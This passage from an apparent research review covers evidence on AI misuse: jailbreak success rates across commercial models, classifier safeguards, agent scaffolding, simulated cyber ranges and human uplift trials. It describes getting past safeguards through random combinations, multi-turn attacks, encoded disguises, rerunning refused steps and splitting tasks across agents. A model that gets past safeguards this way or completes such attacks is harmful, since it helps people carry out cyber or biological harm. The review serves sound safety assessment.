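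The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would succeed is probably below 0.3 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is only about 5 per cent (0.997^1000). An attacker would then expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many without success, the bound would be about ten times as high. The bound therefore partly reflects how many combinations FAR.AI tested, and the real cost could be far higher.

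The "hundredfold" gap that FAR.AI advertised is between this bound and the cost for Grok 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap is about fiftyfold. Both gaps shrink if the attacker fully tests every candidate instead of screening out the bad ones first. The median cost over the five domains then rises to $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini, while the bound for the other two models stays at $14,200.

#### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

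FAR.AI published the results alongside a "Minimal Standard", which lists the attacks that a leading model ought to withstand. Every attack that succeeded in the tests was of a known type, and other developers already use publicly described defences against it. Ordinary engineering could therefore have prevented these failures. A model that passes has resisted a sample of fixed, widely accessible attacks in five domains, but could still be vulnerable to more sophisticated ones.

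Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is true, and FAR.AI does not claim otherwise. But it is a weak defence here, because the models themselves classified nearly all the requests as harmful, and the judge counted only answers with specific, usable content.

### Single prompts and conversations

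Cisco, which sells security products, tested a different set of 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). The company sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.2 to 64.9 per cent of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.9 to 88.3 per cent of the time.

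The ranking of models changed as well. The table shows eight of the 15.

| Model | Success with a single prompt (%) | Success over several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
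| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but fails more than twice as often in conversation. Nova 2 Lite does poorly on single prompts but has the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversation. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt scores could easily choose a model that fails more often in conversation.

The single prompts and the conversations do not appear to use matched requests, so the results may not mean that conversation makes some models more resistant. Many of the single prompts sought profanity, hate speech or specialised advice, and the Cisco team chose its prompts partly because they were known to succeed often. The Nova models may just handle one set of requests better than the other. The comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning is cleaner, since the model and test were otherwise the same.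 Turning reasoning on roughly halved its rate in conversation. An application's developer can change that setting without users knowing.

Conley and Chang also sorted the conversations into five broad strategies. The success rate depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all the models, the strategies' success rates ranged from 20 to 30 per cent. Within any one strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

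These rates are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's. Cisco tested models without the content filters that a finished product might have, while FAR.AI tested whatever protection each developer placed around its model. Cisco also relied on existing labels of success without rechecking them. It counted individual attacks, with nearly five per conversation, so results within a conversation are probably related and small differences between models mean little. An earlier study by the same two researchers, in November 2025, showed the same broad pattern. According to CFO Dive, it found open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable over several turns as to single prompts.

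### Models protected by classifiers

Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers in February 2025 and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May. OpenAI followed in July with a layered system of safeguards for ChatGPT Agent. Skilled testers soon got past both companies' safeguards. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Opus 4, including those against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and had helped both companies address them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same period, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, although dedicated safety engineering had made this much harder.

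The newer versions have held up better. Testers found few serious weaknesses in Cunningham and colleagues' revised classifiers. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, which runs behind classifiers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak on either. The two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences.

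They also recorded how often each system blocked a direct request before the model began to answer. Fable 5's system blocked every request in every domain. All four systems blocked at least four fifths of requests in biology, the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. Outside biology, Gemini's system blocked almost nothing. This suggests that separate filters explain much of the resistance to jailbreaks, but they cannot explain all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked hardly any chemical requests at that stage, yet the model resisted every combination. Grok's system blocked almost 40 per cent of them, yet it had many universal jailbreaks in that domain.

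The design and timing of the July test favoured the models that did best. It did not measure how often a system refuses legitimate requests, and it took place before Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's very strict biology safeguards in August, so the result does not cover the classifier now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had also spent part of the previous year fixing weaknesses that FAR.AI itself had found, so their defences may be especially good against the kind of attack FAR.AI tends to use.

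### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that repeatedly change an attack in response to the target's behaviour. They expect these methods to be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test that produced the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore excluded the methods most likely to succeed against them. These methods are expensive, which protects the two models more from casual attackers than from well-funded ones.

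Attackers can automate some of the persistence. Research published in *Nature Communications* found that reasoning models can get past other models' safeguards with little human help. Its headline success rate of 97.14 per cent covers combinations of models tested under particular conditions, so it is not the chance that a given model will get past another's safeguards.

Tests for Gray Swan's public tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The article gives no rate for this finding. Its percentages are for other problems, such as prompt injection, where the best model failed 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and the worst 94.3 per cent, so they do not measure how well chemical and biological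 safeguards hold.

Gray Swan works for the leading laboratories. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. None of this shows that the findings are wrong. A company would normally have a reason to soften bad news about its customers' safeguards, but one that sells protection also gains when buyers worry.

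### Differences between developers

The most consistent finding across the tests is that safeguards vary greatly between developers. In Kumar and colleagues' 2025 tests, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time on the most resistant model and 96 per cent on the least. FAR.AI and Cisco found gaps of a similar kind in 2026, with newer models and different methods. Overall protection therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker can switch to a weaker model.

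General ability explains little of the gaps between models. Davies compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). He attributes resistance to how much a developer invests in safety. In Cisco's tests, GPT-5.4 failed in about 25 per cent of the attacks over several turns, while its smaller and less capable versions, Mini and Nano, failed in about 12 and 13 per cent. These results fit Wei and colleagues' prediction that making models larger would not, by itself, make them safer.

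Developers' statements are a poor guide to these differences. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviews what companies had published about earlier models. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI claimed its models gave harmful answers to only 1 per cent of harmful requests under a jailbreak, even without filters. FAR.AI tested a later Grok model and found dozens of universal jailbreaks by random search alone. Both results could be accurate, since a model can resist one jailbreak and fail against many others. But xAI's figure would have misled customers.

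Independent rankings can disagree too. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from F5 Labs, another security vendor, places Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Anthropic models. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards since the older versions that FAR.AI and Cisco tested, or F5's index may measure something different.

Developers can also change safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio found that scores on its biology test shifted from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers adjust the systems around their models. A test result therefore describes a model's safeguards on the date of the test. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro at the beginning of July and the other three models two weeks later, and the safeguards on any of the four could have changed since.

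### From a harmful answer to harm

Most of these tests stop once a model has answered. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that current evaluations largely cover model-level safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Omitting these can make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, but an ordinary customer who tried the same might lose their account well before finding anything that worked.

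The answer may also be wrong. FAR.AI's judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful elements on a list prepared for that request. Nobody checked whether following the answer would work. The people who validated the judge were experts in attacking models but had no specialist training in chemistry or biology, and they were told to look only for enough detail that a specialist could assess the answer.

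Researchers sometimes describe test results in stronger terms than their methods support. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism found that almost a third of models' answers gave "meaningful uplift" to someone preparing a terrorist act. Scoring an answer can show that a model complied with a request, but establishing uplift requires trials with people.

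## Experiments on what agent scaffolding adds

A chatbot's harmful answer is text that someone still has to act on. A scaffold automates part of that work by letting the model take actions, receive the results and continue.

### The parts of a scaffold

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and the owner asks a model to fix this. A bare model can guess that the payment page resends an order when somebody double-clicks, and write a fix. The owner then has to find the right file, paste in the fix, test it and report back to the model.

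A scaffold automates this exchange by running the model in a loop of planning, acting and checking. The model might first reproduce the double charge on a test copy of the shop, then change the code and rerun the test. If the customer still pays twice, the model can reject its first guess and try another. A bare model gets no test results, so it cannot correct itself in this way.

The scaffold gives the model a list of tools it can use to act, such as one that opens files and one that runs programs. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The model therefore isn't limited to what it learned in training or what the owner pasted in.

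A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, and it sees nothing from earlier requests unless the software sends it again. A long repair can produce more files, error messages and failed attempts than the model can read together. The scaffold can provide memory by saving notes for later or by replacing older exchanges with a summary (called compaction). Without either, the agent may retry a fix it has already ruled out.

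Some scaffolds also have a lead agent that hands work to others. One agent might search the shop's code while another goes through the payment records. They can work at the same time, and the details of one job do not take up space the other needs. The lead agent then combines their reports, but a mistake in one report can mislead it.

None of these parts changes the model. If the model does not understand payment systems, a loop mostly gives it more chances to be wrong. But a scaffold can help a lot when the model can do each part of a job and tends to lose track or make occasional slips. Intruders have used scaffolds for the same reason, including in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

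### Why small error rates ruin long tasks

If a task has n steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. If the agent notices a share d of its failures and retries each of those once, the probability of success at each step rises to p + (1 − p)dp. The table applies this to a task of 32 steps.

| Success rate per attempt | Failures noticed and retried once | Chance of completing 32 steps |
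|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 19% |
| 95% | Half | 43% |
| 95% | All | 92% |
| 99% | None | 72% |

By checking its work, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time can go from usually failing a multi-step task to usually succeeding, without getting better at any single step. It then does better than a model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step but never checks its work.

The calculation assumes that all the steps are necessary and equally difficult, that failures are independent, and that a failed attempt does no lasting damage. Real tasks can be easier or harder than this implies. An agent may find a way around a step it cannot do, or it may make an early mistake that ruins the later steps. If the model is incapable of a step, retrying it will not help.

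Models do not always notice their own failures. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tests them on multi-stage cyberattacks in *CyScenarioBench*. It reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But the failures it describes suggest that these tests overestimate it, since a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks suggest.

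### One model in two harnesses

To measure what a scaffold adds, researchers need to change the scaffold and keep the model the same. ARC Prize did this in September 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and goals themselves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published results for the same model in two scaffolds on the same day.

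The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score in the standard harness | Score in the Provider Adapter | Gap in percentage points |
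|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores were 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the adapter. These came from different effort settings, but the gap was nearly as large when both ran at maximum effort. The adapter did better with reasoning turned off than the standard harness did with reasoning at its maximum. It also cost less at every setting (about $17,300 compared with $26,100 at maximum effort), probably because the model did not have to keep working out the same things. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens overall.

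OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled in July when the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize's later results make the claim more credible.

Gains from a better harness are easily mistaken for gains from a better model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points. The reports that made this comparison credited both gains to the model.

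ARC Prize also looked at Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In one maze game it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. A capable model can therefore build some of its own scaffold, which leaves less for the user to supply.

These were puzzle games with fixed rules, so the 37-point gain cannot be used to estimate how much scaffolding would help with hacking or fraud. The size of the gain also depends on the standard harness, which lacked features that OpenAI had designed for the model, so some of the gain may be lost performance that the adapter restored. Even so, a misuse assessment that uses a poor harness can badly underestimate what a user with a better one could do.

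### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in from outside.

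AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the April version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The gain between the two Mythos Preview versions could be chance, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the April version had never completed it, so the improvement was probably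 real.

The simple reliability calculation fits these results only roughly. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to fail at every step and had stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95 per cent per step. It should then have finished about two runs in ten, but it finished none. This could be chance, since it would happen about 9 per cent of the time, or some of the later steps could be much harder than others.

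AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, describes a similar stall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold is more likely to help with poor planning than with missing skill, so the cause affects how much an attacker could gain from building one.

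AISI's experiments do show that it matters how long the scaffold lets the loop run. AISI measures this in tokens and allowed up to 100 million for each attempt on The Last Ones. Models kept making progress as the allowance grew, and AISI expects recent ones would have continued beyond the limit. AISI's tests of shorter tasks, where the usual limit is 2.5 million tokens, provide a small example. GPT-5.5 always succeeded at five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and always succeeded at the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

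Running the loop for longer adds a modest cost. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than models that were already several months old.

AISI used a simple scaffold for its shorter tasks, partly so that it could compare models over time, and says that this understates what models can do with stronger scaffolds. Its published results mainly compare models with one another, so they do not show how many more of the 32 steps a model would complete with a better scaffold.

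### Harder networks and missing defenders

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. AISI notes that it had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the agent was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Retrying a failed step was therefore less risky than it would be in a defended network. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time per step and retries every failure once has a 92 per cent chance of completing 32 steps. If each first failure also carried a 20 per cent chance that a defender would notice and remove the agent, that chance would fall to about 68 per cent. A competent security team might also notice some of the successful steps.

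AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

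A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times out of twelve, so a perfect record does not prove that a model always succeeds. Even so, this result is far more consistent than anything AISI reported from The Last Ones in the spring, and it was achieved on a harder network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

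Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy problems in a test suite that uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra also did better on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, the kind of test in which earlier models had trouble combining their skills.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift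 in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the result also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could indeed improve the results. But the accidental head start may also have raised the success rate, so that rate is not clearly a minimum for the network that AISI meant to build. It is even less of a minimum for a real company with people watching its systems. An outside attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards and gain access to the network first.

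Adding defenders to such a test is expensive, but Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it is now necessary because models have outgrown the simpler settings. They add that the outcome will depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that evades a tired junior analyst may do much worse against an experienced team, so a single success rate will not describe both cases.

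### Why agents are harder to safeguard

A long task gives the model many opportunities to refuse, but a scaffold can send a refused step again. If the model refused one harmful step in ten and every refusal ended the task, an agent would complete a 32-step task only about 3 per cent of the time. With one retry per step and independent refusals, 99 per cent of steps would get through and the agent would complete the task 72 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. A refusal therefore protects much better if it stops the whole task, for example by suspending the session, than if it blocks only one step.

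Stopping whole tasks is hard on honest users, though. If a check wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of legitimate steps and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 15 per cent of legitimate 32-step tasks. A programmer could lose hours of work to one false alarm. Some checks also require extra runs of the model, and Mia and colleagues point out that an agent may need these extra runs each time it plans, uses a tool or verifies a result.

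When a lead agent assigns the work, each of the other agents may see only a harmless-looking part of the project. This is task splitting, with software now dividing and reassembling the work. The lead agent still needs some account of the overall aim, even if it is a false one, so its instructions are a good place to look for signs of harm. The company can check those instructions only if the lead agent runs on its own service. It sees much less if the user runs the lead agent on an open-weight model and sends the company only separate parts of the project.

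An agent with stored memory may also save a harmful instruction in one session and act on it in a later one, when a filter that reads only the current conversation would find nothing suspicious. Mia and colleagues describe the evidence for jailbreaks through memory as limited, and the one method they discuss works only if the agent later retrieves what it stored.

The most important difference is that agents can do damage before they write a final answer. A company can withhold a chatbot's reply if a classifier flags it, but withholding an agent's last message doesn't undo a money transfer or restore deleted files. The safeguard has to check each action before the scaffold carries it out, often with little information. For example, deleting a folder of old backups could be routine maintenance or preparation for extortion.

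Existing benchmarks only partly measure what scaffolding adds. AgentHarm, from 2024, tests whether jailbroken agents will complete harmful multi-step tasks that require tools. It extended measurement beyond the text of a reply to whether the agent completed the task. But according to Mia and colleagues, it covers only English, leaves out multi-turn attacks, and uses tools made specially for the test. A later line of work, STAC, examines sequences of tool actions that can be harmful in combination. Mia and colleagues find that its tests also cover a limited range of tools and agents.

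Mia and colleagues tested two small models and scored their intermediate steps as well, which better matches how agents cause harm. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. It also claims improvement in severe cases where the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request. Task splitting would matter most in these cases, but OpenAI assessed its own model, so its claims need independent confirmation.

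Tests of willingness and tests of ability also have to be read together. AgentHarm measures whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and Zero Energy measures what agents can do with their safeguards turned off. An attacker using a commercial model needs it to be both willing and able at every step of the task. A model that looks dangerous on one test could still be of little use to that attacker if its safeguards interrupted the work too often, or if it complied but could not finish.

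## Trials of whether the help obtained is useful

An answer from a model may not give a person a new ability, because the answer may be wrong or the person may be unable to follow it. Researchers therefore measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the alternatives, usually the internet.

Definitions of uplift vary. Anthropic counts only help that a person could not have got from other sources, while *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts any improvement on what a person can do with public tools. If a person could have found the same material after a month of reading, the model gives no uplift by Anthropic's definition, but a trial with a deadline could well show some.

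Gupta and colleagues, an Amazon-led team, tested an unreleased model with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant science. The participants planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, some used the model from the start, and some planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

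Good answers did not always produce uplift. In chemistry, the specialists rated 69 per cent of the model's instruction as expert level or better, but the plans did not meet the study's test for material uplift. Only the radiological plans met that test, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields.

An improvement passed that test only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise a plan. This guards against chance findings, but a model could fail the test and still provide uplift, for example by helping people start a plan but doing little for a finished draft. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are informed guesses about what would have worked. Amazon says it then added safeguards and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

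### Whether a jailbreak makes the model worse

These comparisons assume that the user gets the model's full ability. A jailbreak might reduce it, for example because the model has to work out a disguised request before answering. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80 per cent of questions right and gets 60 per cent right when jailbroken, the tax is 25 per cent. Jailbroken accuracy excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives.

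Harmful answers are hard to grade, so the researchers used maths problems and multiple-choice biosecurity questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions by instructing or training them to, or by rewording the maths problems to sound criminal. They then tried eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The worst attack reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92 per cent. In one test, the share of school maths problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved fell from 94 per cent to about 8 per cent. Other attacks, including retraining the model to undo its refusals, barely reduced accuracy, so getting past a safeguard does not necessarily make the answers worse. How often an attack got an answer did not predict whether the answer was right. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26 per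 cent. The largest Llama model did no better than the smaller ones.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, came to a different conclusion about newer models. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked the company's deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and counted the best result, and they did the same without a jailbreak. The average loss in performance was 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort.

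| Multiple-choice test | Haiku 4.5, normal (%) | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken (%) | Opus 4.6, normal (%) | Opus 4.6, jailbroken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory procedures | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Multi-step molecular biology | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

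Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the last test, which accounts for most of its remaining loss, and about 3.5 per cent on average on the other four. Reasoning effort also matters. The published scores imply that the same model lost about 11 per cent on average without the extra reasoning.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the kinds of attack they tested. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study disguised the text with some form of code, which stronger models could read but weaker ones often could not. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding correlated strongly with success at answering (r = 0.79). Nikolić and colleagues found the heaviest losses in attacks where another model rewrites the request. Rewriting can remove a detail of the question, and a more capable model cannot recover it. That would explain why ability helped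 in one study and size did not in the other. But the studies also used different models and subjects, and neither isolated the cause.

They agree that some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's accuracy, and an attacker needs only one. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested was an automated search, an adaptive method of the kind FAR.AI left out of its leaderboard. It got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on three models, and it lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2 per cent. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer get past the company's classifiers, so the quality of the answers may hardly matter for someone who cannot run such a search.

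Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with an agent on 30 biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent on average. The researchers suggest that small errors build up over many steps. In the earlier example of a 32-step task, lowering the success rate per step from 99 to 97 per cent would cut the chance of finishing from 72 to 38 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because the researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks to agents, and a more skilled attacker might lose less performance. The agents also often dropped the disguise partway through, which a monitor could have noticed.

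Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. This advice seems right for single questions, though both studies used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and the newer study covers only one company's models.

### Novices at a computer

A correct answer may not be useful to the person who gets it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to work on at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models from the first half of 2025.

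The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison is limited because only ten of the novices, all without a scientific background, took those tests, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

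The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 per cent and novices with models scored 25 per cent, so the study partly measured how reliably people passed on a model's answers. In one task, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and the advantage of using models disappeared (53 per cent with models, 58 per cent without). Much of the help may therefore have been in finding the right source, although the researchers also accidentally left out part of that task's instructions.

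Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But participants who mentioned no difficulty may not have encountered any, and a test question differs from a request by someone who has to hide a harmful aim.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner do the physical work.

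In one trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for a sensitive biological workflow. Assessors did not know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mostly measured how useful the help was rather than how hard it was to get.

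Four of the people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of those without (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people succeeded with models than without. Active Site's summary of its trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. However, the 22 steps are not independent evidence, because a person who gets stuck early also misses the later steps.

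Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that models helped at all. They chose this method after seeing the completion numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

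The participants' behaviour suggests why high test scores did not carry over. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone is a better way to learn a manual skill. Models also often got details wrong, which a novice may not notice. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

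### What the null result excludes

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent respectively. The actual rates were much lower, and each group had too few successes to estimate the difference between the groups with much precision.

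The researchers calculated that if models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance was 73 per cent.

The study does rule out very large effects under these conditions. A fivefold increase would have meant about 25 successes among the 77 people with models, and there were four. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that an increase in novices' skill does not raise risk by the same factor.

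The result also applies only to novices with four hours of training in using models, and the models are now more than a year old. Better models, better software around them or more practice could increase how much models help. But the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so even the few who completed the core sequence did not show that they could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

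### What developers conclude about their own models

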